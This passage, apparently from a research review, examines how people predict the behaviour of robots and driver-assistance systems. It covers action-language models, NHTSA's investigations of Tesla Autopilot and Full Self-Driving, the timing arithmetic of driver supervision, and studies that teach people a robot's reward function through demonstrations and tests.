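The familiarisation results probably also overstate how well people would learn to predict a learned robot. HERB's movements all came from one optimiser with a fixed cost function, and people still stopped improving well short of perfect accuracy. A policy that samples its actions gives people even less of a pattern to learn.

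A robot can also signal its next action with more than the path of its arm. Lee (2017), in *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describes factory workers who felt safe close to a robot because its eyes seemed to show what it would do next. Its designers had programmed the eyes only to follow the arm's trajectory. The survey also describes a study in which 273 people watched animated robots and found the robots' actions easier to read when the robots showed forethought before acting. Both kinds of signal require some advance knowledge of the movement. A designer who scripts a robot has that knowledge, but a policy that generates one short burst of movement at a time may not plan far enough ahead for a useful glance.

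Robots could give earlier notice by using language, and European machinery rules require some machines to communicate their planned actions. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a single network to produce both a movement and a sentence describing the robot's immediate next step. They started from PaliGemma, a model with about 3 billion parameters that produces text from images and text. They divided the possible movements into numbered bins and added a new "word" to the model's vocabulary for each bin, so the model could write out a movement as it would a sentence. They trained it on recordings of an arm pushing objects around a board, with captions for each step.

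The researchers report that in many cases both outputs improved when the model produced them together, but the evidence for this is weak. They scored the movements by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the predicted movement points the same way as the demonstrator's and 0 when the two are at right angles. With 10 bins, the coarsest set, adding the sentence raised the average from 0.006 to 0.145. With 50 bins, the average fell from 0.015 to 0.011. The best average, for a model with extra training on questions about robot videos, was 0.16, so even this model's movements had little relation to the direction the demonstrator chose.

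The sentences are also hard to score. The researchers counted the words and phrases that matched the human caption, so the model lost credit for writing "move" where the caption had "place", although the two can mean the same thing on this board. All of these scores come from comparisons with recorded data, and nobody worked beside the arm, so the study doesn't show whether the sentences help a person anticipate what the arm will do.

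The model's movements were slightly more accurate when it produced the movement before the sentence. A robot built this way would have to delay its movement until it had finished the sentence, or the announcement would come too late to be useful. Mazzola and colleagues add that spoken explanations can be long-winded and disrupt the interaction, especially in groups. Wulff and colleagues suggest producing a new sentence only once the robot has completed the previous step.

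The bigger problem is that the sentence may be wrong. Wulff and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the movement will match it, even though the same network produces both. People at least keep watching a silent arm, as the tea-order participants did when they looked back to check. If the arm announces a move to the left and then swings right, a partner who believed the announcement may already have a hand in the way.

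## Supervision: what drivers expected of Tesla's driver assistance

Millions of Teslas on American roads can steer and brake while the driver watches, and the driver has to step in when the car gets something wrong. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has reviewed hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's two driver-assistance products, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Its documents show that many drivers stepped in too late or not at all, but they contain much less information about what those drivers expected their cars to do.

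### NHTSA's analysis of Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as a Level 2 system, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise constantly and take over when necessary.

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises the results. The investigators analysed crashes, tested cars, compared Autopilot with rival systems and had human-factors specialists assess how Autopilot kept drivers involved.

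They started with 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch Autosteer off, apparently by accident, and the car left the road.

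NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives more detail on the frontal crashes, which killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. In 59 of these crashes it would have been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. In the 135 incidents with data on how drivers responded, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, a Tesla drove at highway speed into the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

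The accidental switch-offs had a different cause. Rival systems let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed lane-keeping on their own. Autosteer resisted the driver's steering and then shut off, while the cruise control kept the car moving. Of the 55 crashes of this type that the investigators studied most closely, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did a lot of the driving but did too little to keep drivers involved, and that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Rival companies mostly used words like "assist" and "team" instead.

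### The recall and the doubts about it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars by sending them a software update. Tesla conceded in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". But it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis, and said it was holding the recall voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It maintained that the driver operates the car, and must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene at all times.

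NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

- an optional setting that starts Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, and switches off both Autosteer and cruise control if the driver overrides the steering
- stricter attention requirements near traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
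- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models

Only the first of these directly helps drivers understand what the car is doing. If the cruise control shuts off along with Autosteer, the car slows down noticeably, so the driver can feel that it is no longer driving itself. The other four are meant to get drivers to pay attention.

On the day it closed the Autopilot case, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars: 9 frontal crashes, 6 in which the car lost grip and 5 in which Autopilot was switched off by accident. When its engineers tested the update with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began. In cars that were already on the road when they received the update, the one-pull setting was off by default. Drivers had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off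 again even while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems (Fortune, 2024).

Twenty crashes don't show that the update was useless, because one would also need to know how far people had driven on Autopilot with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileages. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, but not whether the update worked.

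### What changed when a network learned to drive

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, where it has to handle junctions and traffic lights, but it is still a Level 2 system. In earlier versions, neural networks interpreted the camera images, and engineers wrote much of the code that chose what the car should do. Tesla said in its release notes for version 12, which reached ordinary customers in early 2024, that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city driving. In an "end-to-end" system like this, training rather than engineer-written code determines how the images become steering and braking.

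Drivers could never read the old code, so replacing it with a network affects them mainly by changing the mistakes the car makes. If a hand-written rule for red lights is wrong, an engineer can find it and see which junctions it affects. A network has no such rule, so its mistakes at junctions can be as uneven as those of any other learned policy.

Retraining a network to fix one behaviour can alter others, so an update may bring new mistakes. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the word "regressions", which appears frequently in the company's internal documents about performance. Engineers usually use the term for things a new version does worse than the old one.

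The FSD investigations cover versions from before and after the switch to end-to-end learning, so they are not a test of that method alone. The one fatal crash in NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached ordinary customers.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

That investigation began in October 2024. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA is examining whether the system detects when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions impairing its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's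 driver-assistance system*, the agency was also checking whether six more crashes were related.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to its detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. As of March, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

A second investigation, from October 2025, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. Most of the reports involve cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that the fault was repeatable. Only local drivers could have learned to expect trouble there. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem at that junction.

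Asianet Newsable reported that by the time NHTSA wrote to Tesla that December, the agency's count had risen to 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media. Tesla has asked for more time to answer. According to a memo published by NHTSA (2026) in January, Tesla said that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome" and that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to provide one set of answers.

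NHTSA's visibility case now focuses more on what drivers understand. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla for any research comparing what customers expect FSD to do in poor visibility with what it can do. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

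The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies that the system is more capable than it is. In one, Tesla says that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a driver asks whether he can text while using FSD, and Musk answers, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". These statements are hard to reconcile with Tesla's position that FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times.

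Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to October and lists no outcome for either FSD investigation or for the query into the Autopilot recall. The allegations about FSD therefore remain unproven. By that month, the visibility case covered about 3.2 million cars. In a case about Autopilot, however, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

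### How much time a supervisor has

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stopped truck and is not going to brake. The driver has to notice the truck, predict that the car won't stop for it, decide to intervene and press the brake. The car then needs room to stop. At speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$, which it would have covered in $v/2a$ seconds without braking. If the truck comes into view $T$ seconds before impact, the driver can stop in time only if

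$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{predict}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \;\le\; T - \frac{v}{2a}$$

With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, $v/2a$ is about 2.1 seconds. So if the truck is visible for 5 seconds, the driver has 2.9 seconds before they must start braking. If noticing takes 1 second, deciding 0.5 and moving a foot to the brake 0.7 (made-up but plausible figures), that leaves 0.7 seconds for the prediction.

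A driver who is watching the road and already knows that the car tends to miss stopped trucks can brake almost immediately and stop about 20 metres short. An equally attentive driver who expects the car to brake will probably wait to see whether it does. If she waits one second, she starts braking 54 metres from the truck, needs 64 metres to stop, and hits it at 12 metres per second (27 mph).

The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much time drivers had in the frontal crashes that NHTSA timed:

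| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time for the driver, if travelling at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 7.9 seconds or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 2.9 to 7.9 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | up to 2.9 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | none |

In the first row, a driver could have waited five seconds for the car to react and still stopped, but in the third, even a short wait could have used up all the available time. The real speeds varied, and swerving can be quicker than stopping. NHTSA also points out that braking late still makes a crash less severe.

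The driver has even less time when the car itself creates the danger. Suppose it is travelling at 15 metres per second on a two-lane road and swerves into the oncoming lane, where another car is 60 metres away and approaching at the same speed. They will meet in 2 seconds. Noticing, deciding and acting took 2.2 seconds in the truck example, so a driver who reacts that slowly is too late even if she recognises the car's mistake at once. She needs to have anticipated the swerve and have her hands ready to hold the wheel. NHTSA's traffic-violation investigation focuses on whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision", and some of the reports describe a car entering an oncoming lane with little notice or chance to intervene.

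### Inattention and wrong expectations

A driver may brake late because they are looking at a phone or because they are watching the road and trust the car to stop, and the braking alone does not show which. NHTSA worked mainly from onboard video, event recorders, data logs and Tesla's accounts of crashes. These can show what a driver did, but nobody had asked the drivers beforehand what they thought their cars would do. NHTSA inferred the gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do from the crashes, the system's design and a comparison with rival systems.

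Inattention better explains the crashes in which the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more, because probably few drivers watched a truck get closer for that long while expecting the car to brake. For hazards visible for two to five seconds, either explanation could be right.

The accidental switch-offs are better evidence of wrong beliefs, because the drivers seem to have thought that Autosteer was still on. NHTSA still considers driver disengagement a key factor in these crashes, since a driver who was paying attention might have noticed the car drifting. In the crashes on slippery roads, the car usually left its lane almost immediately after losing its grip, so watching closely would have helped little. The driver needed to know beforehand not to use Autopilot on that road, where using it was outside Tesla's recommendations. NHTSA's figures don't show how many drivers knew this and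 ignored it.

The complaints about FSD come from people who were paying enough attention to see their car go through a red light or turn into the wrong lane. Some say the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. These complaints suggest that attentive drivers do get surprised, but they don't show how often, because drivers who anticipated a mistake and prevented it had less reason to complain.

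Wrong expectations can also cause inattention, because a driver who thinks the car can handle everything sees no reason to watch the road. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, which investigators had not confirmed. If his account is true, he may have gone to sleep because he thought the car could drive without his attention.

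Some crashes involve neither problem. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) described a Tesla that was reportedly using driver assistance when it hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that federal investigators later found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

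### Whether monitoring or better driving would be enough

Arguably, drivers don't need to understand the car if something makes them watch the road. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes works the same way whether the car runs on hand-written code or a neural network. It could probably have prevented many of the crashes in which the hazard was visible for a long time, and building it is much easier than teaching millions of drivers an accurate mental model of the car.

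Tesla's monitoring has not been good enough to test this properly. By the time NHTSA closed an earlier investigation, prompted by a fatal crash in 2016, Autopilot locked drivers out for the rest of the drive if they ignored its warnings. NHTSA identified no defect trend at that time. In a later investigation, EA22-002, it found that drivers had crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. Since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a cabin camera, but according to the owner's manual, as cited by Digital Trends, camera monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Owners have also reportedly fooled it with plastic doll heads.

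A better camera could fix those faults, but it would still only check where the driver is looking. In the truck example, the driver who waited a second would have passed any test of attention. Monitoring helps with noticing, and the driver still has to predict what the car will do. (Drivers might learn in advance when to take control if they saw the right examples of the car's behaviour, which researchers have tried with critical states.)

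A car that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision if drivers stay equally alert, but they may not. Suppose FSD makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers fail to catch 1% of them, causing one crash per 100,000 miles. If the system improves to one mistake every 10,000 miles but drivers relax and miss 10% of them, the crash rate stays the same. People who have seen a car drive well for months have good reason to relax, and many people in the fire experiment followed their robot even after seeing it get lost.

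Tesla says FSD is already far safer than human drivers, but a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. While investigating Autopilot, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report. NHTSA also wrote in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that many of Tesla's crash reports arrived several months or more after the crash. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 in June 2024.

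Driver monitoring seems the more urgent fix for the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA documented, since so many drivers had several seconds to react and did nothing. It will help less with a car that drives well for months and then suddenly turns into oncoming traffic. If FSD improves until nobody has to supervise it, drivers' predictions will no longer matter for supervision, but a system that still needs a human to catch its mistakes has to leave enough time to do so.

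## Teaching people a robot's policy with demonstrations and tests

Developers could teach drivers about a car's weaknesses in a short course, before they discover them on the road. The course would include examples of the car's behaviour that correct likely misunderstandings, and questions about what the car would do next. Courses like this have improved people's predictions of what simple simulated robots will do. The gains are modest, though, and don't show up in people's own ratings of what they have learned.

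### Inferring what a robot values

If you see someone walk around a puddle, you conclude that they would rather take a few extra steps than get wet. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the mathematical version of this inference. Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while IRL works backwards from behaviour to the reward functions that would explain it. Engineers developed IRL so that machines could learn from people. The teaching studies reverse these roles, so that a person makes the inference from examples a program chooses. Choosing examples based on a model of how the learner learns is called machine teaching.

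These studies assume that the robot's reward for a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum:

$$R_\theta(\xi) = \theta_1\phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Each feature $\phi$ measures something about the path, such as how close the car came to other cars or how much it turned, and each weight $\theta$ is how much that feature counts in the robot's choice of path. The learner knows the features and has to work out the weights, but only needs a sense of the trade-offs and doesn't have to write down any numbers.

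Huang's method for choosing examples relies on $P_H$, a guess about how likely a person would think a behaviour is if the weights were $\theta$. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested several such guesses. The simplest assumes an exact learner, who rejects any weights that would have produced even a slightly different path. In the right traffic situation, every candidate set of weights leads to a slightly different path, so one example is enough to teach this learner the correct weights.

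Real people can't see such small differences. The researchers therefore also modelled approximate learners, who reject $\theta$ only if the path it predicts, $\xi_\theta$, is clearly different from the one they saw:

$$P_H(\xi \mid \theta) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(\xi, \xi_\theta) \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the version that worked best, $d$ is the average distance between the two paths, and $\tau$ is the largest difference the person overlooks. Other versions compared the paths' rewards, or only the general manoeuvre. Some of them made $\theta$ gradually less likely instead of rejecting it outright.

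The researchers recruited 191 people online and kept data from 161. Participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Then, for six new traffic situations, they picked which of four paths matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence. A confident mistake lowered their score more than a hesitant one. People who saw the examples chosen for the best approximate model scored higher than those who saw the single example chosen for an exact learner (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tried five approximate models and then ran this comparison on the best one. Most of the others did little better than the exact model.

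A single example is also easy to beat. The researchers next compared their method's examples with eight randomly chosen traffic situations, to imitate what a passenger might happen to see. The method's examples did better, but not significantly (p = 0.23).

One reason, evident in the answers, was that people who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. On questions where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither. When the researchers added examples to cover every type of manoeuvre, their method beat the random situations, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random examples that covered every type were not significantly better than the original random situations (p = 0.159). The total number of examples had almost no relation to how well people did.

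This mistake is hard to explain if people infer a reward function and then plan with it. Someone who understood how the car weighs safety against speed would expect it to merge in front when there is room and to brake when there isn't. Many participants seem to have expected the car to repeat what they had seen. Huang and colleagues accept that a model based only on IRL does not fully capture how people generalise from a robot's behaviour.

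### Working out the cost of mud

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a simulated delivery robot that moves on a grid. The robot loses 1 point for every action and another 3 for moving out of a patch of mud, and it gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. The person being taught knows that these three things affect the score, but not by how much.

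Two demonstrations are enough to narrow down the cost of mud:

| Length of detour | Extra cost of detour | Extra cost of mud | What the robot does | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 2 | 3 | Goes around | Mud costs at least 2 |
| 4 actions | 4 | 3 | Goes through | Mud costs at most 4 |

The second map has two patches of mud, but the direct route must incur the penalty only once. If the robot incurred it twice, going through would reduce the reward by 6 and the detour would be worth taking.

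The general rule compares the robot's route with an alternative that the learner might have expected. Let $\mu$ be a list of how often each feature occurs on a route. Since the robot chose its own route, that route must score at least as well as the alternative:

$$\theta^\top\left(\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{alternative}}\right) \ge 0$$

With the features in the order mud, recharging and actions, the first demonstration gives a difference of $(-1, 0, 2)$, because the robot avoided one mud penalty and took two extra actions. The rule then becomes $\theta_{\text{mud}} \le 2\,\theta_{\text{action}}$. Both weights are negative, so the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for an action. The second demonstration gives a difference of $(1, 0, -4)$, so $\theta_{\text{mud}} \ge 4\,\theta_{\text{action}}$ and the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for an action.

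Each of these rules is called a half-space constraint, because it cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side. The weights that satisfy all of a demonstration's constraints form its behaviour equivalence class, the set of reward functions for which the robot's route is the best. A demonstration reveals more about the robot's weights when this set is smaller.

Knowing that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4 is enough to predict whether the robot will cross a single patch. On a grid, any detour between two squares adds an even number of actions, so every penalty in that range leads to the same choice. With several patches, people may need a more exact number. Suppose the robot can either cross three separate patches or take eight extra actions. The true penalty is 3 per patch, so crossing adds 9 and the robot goes around. Someone who thinks the penalty is 2.5 would get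 a total of 7.5 and expect the robot to go straight through.

### Choosing a demonstration that will surprise the learner

The second demonstration is useful because people who have just seen the robot avoid mud may well expect it to take the four-action detour too. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) based a method for choosing demonstrations on this idea in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

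Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) compares the robot's route with routes that differ from it by one initial action. Some of these make no sense to a person, such as one where the robot first avoids the mud and then turns back and goes through it, which no set of reward weights would justify. The 2022 method instead samples beliefs the learner might hold and works out which route each belief predicts. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of what the learner still considers possible, updates the beliefs, and repeats.

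The researchers tested the method on 216 people, who learned about robots in three grid worlds and then drew the routes they expected the robots to take on new maps. The method made no significant difference overall. People who learned from the new demonstrations got 44% of the hardest questions right, compared with 37% for the older method, but only 83% of the easiest, compared with 90%. They also reported more mental effort. In theory, both sets of demonstrations contained the same information by the end. The researchers suspect that the first few new demonstrations were too surprising for people to absorb.

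The same study found a good way to predict which questions people would get wrong. The researchers estimated each map's difficulty from the share of a typical learner's possible beliefs that would lead to the right answer. People got 86% of the easy maps right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. This difficulty estimate may be more useful than the teaching method itself, since developers could use it to find where users are most likely to misjudge a robot and add warnings.

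### Updating the lesson when someone gets it wrong

A fixed course doesn't adjust for people who fail to learn a lesson when they see it. In a 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues added tests so that the program could detect what a learner had missed.

The program represents the learner's beliefs with a particle filter, which is a collection of guesses (particles) with a probability attached to each. Here, each particle $\theta_i$ is one set of weights that the person might have in mind, and $q_i$ is its probability. After a demonstration or a wrong answer, the program updates the probabilities:

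$$q_i \leftarrow \frac{q_i\,f(\theta_i)}{\sum_j q_j\,f(\theta_j)}, \qquad f(\theta_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n^\top\theta_i \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, n^\top \theta_i} & \text{if } n^\top\theta_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The vector $n$ points towards the side of the half-space boundary that fits the evidence. Particles on that side keep their weight, while those on the other side lose more of it the further they are from the boundary, at a rate set by the constant $\kappa$. No particle's weight reaches zero, so the program can still revise its estimate of what the learner believes.

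Suppose there are only three particles, equally likely at first, with penalties for mud of 1, 3 and 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each piece of evidence that contradicts a particle multiplies that particle's weight by 0.2.

| | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the two-action detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| After the robot goes through the mud | 14% | 71% | 14% |
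| After the learner wrongly predicts a four-action detour | 9% | 45% | 45% |

The wrong answer makes sense only if the learner thinks the penalty for mud is more than 4. The program therefore goes back to treating 5 as a value the learner may well believe, as if they had never seen the second demonstration.

To keep the model usable, the program draws a new set of particles concentrated around the likely ones when most of the probability ends up on a handful. It resets the model when an answer contradicts nearly everything in it. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), which includes this work, criticises the earlier method of Huang and colleagues for keeping the same list of candidate reward functions throughout, which makes the method depend heavily on the initial candidates.

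The course consists of short lessons, such as one on the penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations in a lesson, the learner draws the route they expect the robot to take on a new map. If they get it wrong, the program shows them the right route next to their own, gives another demonstration aimed at their mistake, and tests them again. If they fail that test too, it gives them only tests and corrections until they get one right. This follows a finding from education research that people learn from taking tests, not just from studying.

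### How much the tests helped

Lee and colleagues collected data online from 206 people and analysed the data from 68 in each of three groups. One group saw only demonstrations. The partial-feedback group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if theirs was wrong. The full-feedback group received all of this plus the extra demonstrations and tests. The researchers disguised mud and the other objects as coloured shapes so nobody could rely on what they already knew about mud.

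Every participant learned two tasks. In the delivery task, participants had to weigh mud and recharging against distance. In the skateboard task, the robot could move more efficiently by riding a skateboard, but had to fetch it first. This task was harder because whether the detour was worthwhile depended on both the distance to the skateboard and the distance left to travel afterwards. At the end, participants drew the robot's route on six new maps.

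The researchers scored each route by its regret, the reward the robot would lose by taking the person's route instead of the best one.

| | Demonstrations only | Partial feedback | Full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average regret (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with full feedback than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). Regret with partial feedback did not differ significantly from regret in either of the other conditions, so the study can't separate the benefit of the tests and corrections from that of the extra lessons.

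Most of the effect came from the skateboard task, where full feedback cut regret from 0.62 to 0.33. The overall averages imply that regret in the delivery task fell only from about 0.22 to 0.15. The researchers scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the penalty for one delivery action about 0.21. If the regret scores use the same scale, full feedback eliminated about a third of an unnecessary action per map. People who had seen only demonstrations already did quite well at the delivery task, so they had little room to improve.

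All three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard, which makes the comparison fairer. But with full feedback, people who kept making mistakes got more teaching, while the weakest learners in the first group got no more than anyone else. Although a good course should arguably give struggling learners more teaching, some of the improvement may have come from the extra practice rather than from better-chosen examples.

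### People's ratings of their own understanding

Participants who got full feedback predicted the robot's behavior better, but their ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups (p = 0.41). Their ratings of how much each demonstration or test had improved their understanding did not differ significantly either.

These ratings did reflect the difference in difficulty between the tasks, because people in all three groups rated their understanding lower for the skateboard task and did do worse on it. But each person was taught in only one way, so they had nothing to compare it with. A developer who chose between these courses by asking customers whether they understood the robot would have had no reason to pick the better one.

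People sometimes give better ratings to a teaching method that leaves them worse at predicting the robot. In an exploratory study in his thesis, Lee told some people the reward weights directly, as numbers. They found this easier to use than the full course of demonstrations and tests, but their predictions were significantly worse, especially in the skateboard task. This makes sense, because the numbers seem complete, but someone who knows that mud carries a penalty of 3 still has to compare the total penalty of every plausible route on every new map. People who got both the numbers and the demonstrations also predicted better than those who got only the numbers.

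In an earlier experiment in the thesis, people rated demonstrations as *less* informative when the demonstrations contained more information about the reward function. In the skateboard task, people with partial feedback found their course less usable than people who had seen only demonstrations did. Several people in the partial-feedback group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion. A test that exposes a mistake without further teaching is frustrating, but the person no longer feels sure of a wrong answer.

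Narayan (2025) reports in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that people in pilot sessions often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If that is common, satisfaction ratings will favour courses that leave people's misconceptions uncorrected.

### Learning from a robot's mistakes

In her thesis, Narayan tried another idea from the classroom. Maths students sometimes remember more when they have to explain what is wrong with an incorrect solution, so she showed people incorrect robot routes taken from the most common mistakes in Lee and colleagues' data. One route went through mud that the robot would have avoided, a mistake people make if they think the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two actions.

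All participants saw the same demonstrations and took tests on the same maps, with corrections when they were wrong. The control group only drew the route they expected. A second group also explained their reasoning in writing. A third group first saw a wrong route, explained the error and then drew the right one. Everyone took a final test straight away and was invited back for another 24 to 36 hours later. None of the studies by Lee and colleagues had included a delayed test.

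The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The group that saw wrong routes did not predict the robot significantly better on either test, improve significantly more between the two tests, report learning more or find the course more taxing.

The thesis's abstract nevertheless says the findings suggest that wrong examples and written explanations help people remember the policy. This is based on the average number of correct answers, which rose between the two tests in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the control group. But chance could easily produce differences this large between the groups (p = 0.59 for correct answers and p = 0.23 for regret).

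The study was also very small, and only 30 of its 39 participants came back for the second test. Regret fell the most in the group that only explained their reasoning, but that group shrank from 13 people to 8, while the control group went from 14 to 12. If people who had struggled were less likely to return, the explanations could have looked more effective than they were. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40. The study is therefore not evidence for the idea, though the idea may still be right.

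Two people sorted 363 of the written explanations by type, with moderate agreement. Of the 25 people who had to write explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about drawbacks and trade-offs, as IRL assumes. One of them worked out that recharging was not worth the extra distance. Only 2 mostly copied earlier examples, and one explanation of this kind read "I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously". The others mostly restated the goal or said how confused or confident they were.

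People who reasoned about trade-offs generally predicted the robot better than others did. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people as IRL learners. It gives some support, but the other groups had only 1 to 4 people each, and people who are good at this kind of puzzle may be more likely to reason about trade-offs. A grid of coloured squares with fixed penalties also leaves little else to reason about. In the highway study, where the behaviour looked more like ordinary driving, people seemed more inclined to expect a repeat of what they had seen.

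### Policies with no short reward formula

These robots were all simulated, and each perfectly maximised a reward defined by a few hand-specified features. A VLA that puts cans on a shelf differs from them in ways that matter for this kind of teaching.

The program has to search through the possible demonstrations to choose the best ones. A computer could check them all in the delivery task, which had 25,600 situations, and in the highway task, which had 21,216 traffic situations. For each situation, it also had to work out what the robot would do under many different beliefs about its reward. Nobody can list every arrangement of a kitchen, and there is no well-defined way to work out what a VLA would have done if it had valued something else.

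People also have to know which features matter to the policy. Lee and colleagues told participants this at the start, but with a neural network, even the developers may not know. A policy might depend on the colour of the tablecloth, and a user reasoning carefully about distance and obstacles would never guess it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a related problem that arises when people teach the robot. A real robot arm reports in plain terms which features it has not learned properly, so that people can give it better demonstrations. Similar reports could help people predict what the arm will do, as long as the robot's list of features is right.

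The most serious difference is that learned robots make mistakes. A reward function describes a robot's goal, so teaching it to people helps them predict the robot when it succeeds. But no sensible reward function would explain why the robot in *LIBERO-RECOVER* carried its empty gripper to the plate after missing a bowl. An observer who treated this as a deliberate choice would have to conclude that moving the bowl wasn't part of the robot's goal, while one who had correctly learned that the robot was supposed to move the bowl would have expected it to try again. People who supervise robots most need to predict failures, but a course made up entirely of perfect demonstrations doesn't show them any.

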